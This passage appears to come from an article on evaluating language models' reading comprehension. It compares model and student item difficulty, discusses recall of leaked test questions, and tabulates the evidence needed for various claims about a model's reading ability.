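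The correlations were strongest for one level of the Cambridge exams, ranging from .32 to .56 across models. At .56, the students' results account for only 31% of the variation in the models' probabilities. Most other correlations were weaker, and for some fourth-grade history questions, some models were more confident on the ones that pupils found harder. Larger models did not match the students' pattern of difficulty any better than small ones. Säuberli and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence to fit the same student answers they used for the comparison, so they regard their results as a best case.

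Some of the mismatch may come from recall, since the NAEP questions are available online and a leaked question can be easy for a model even if it is hard for a child. What is difficult for models may also differ from what is difficult for children. Either way, evaluators need to measure difficulty and passage dependence on the models themselves. Human results are still useful for checking that a question is answerable.

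The table lists some claims that an evaluator might make about a model and the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer these questions when it has the passage. | Its score with the passage, on enough questions for a precise estimate |
| These questions require the passage. | A score near chance without the passage, from the same model |
| The model already knows this text. | A clearly higher score on the real text than on its counterpart, both without the passage, supported by name cloze or extraction |
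| Recall raised the model's score on this text. | All four scores from the crossed design, with a check on whether the counterpart is harder to read |
| The model worked out its answers from the text supplied. | High scores on counterparts or unseen texts, low scores without them, and answers that change correctly when the evaluator edits the relevant facts |
| The model follows a text that contradicts what it knows. | Edited passages about facts it demonstrably knows, with a clear instruction to answer from the passage |
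| One model reads better than another. | Scores for both on texts new to both, with and without the passage |
| The model reads as well as people. | The same unseen texts and questions given to a representative group of readers |
| The model understands texts of this kind in general. | Consistent results on many unseen texts, with questions that require connecting distant parts as well as finding details |
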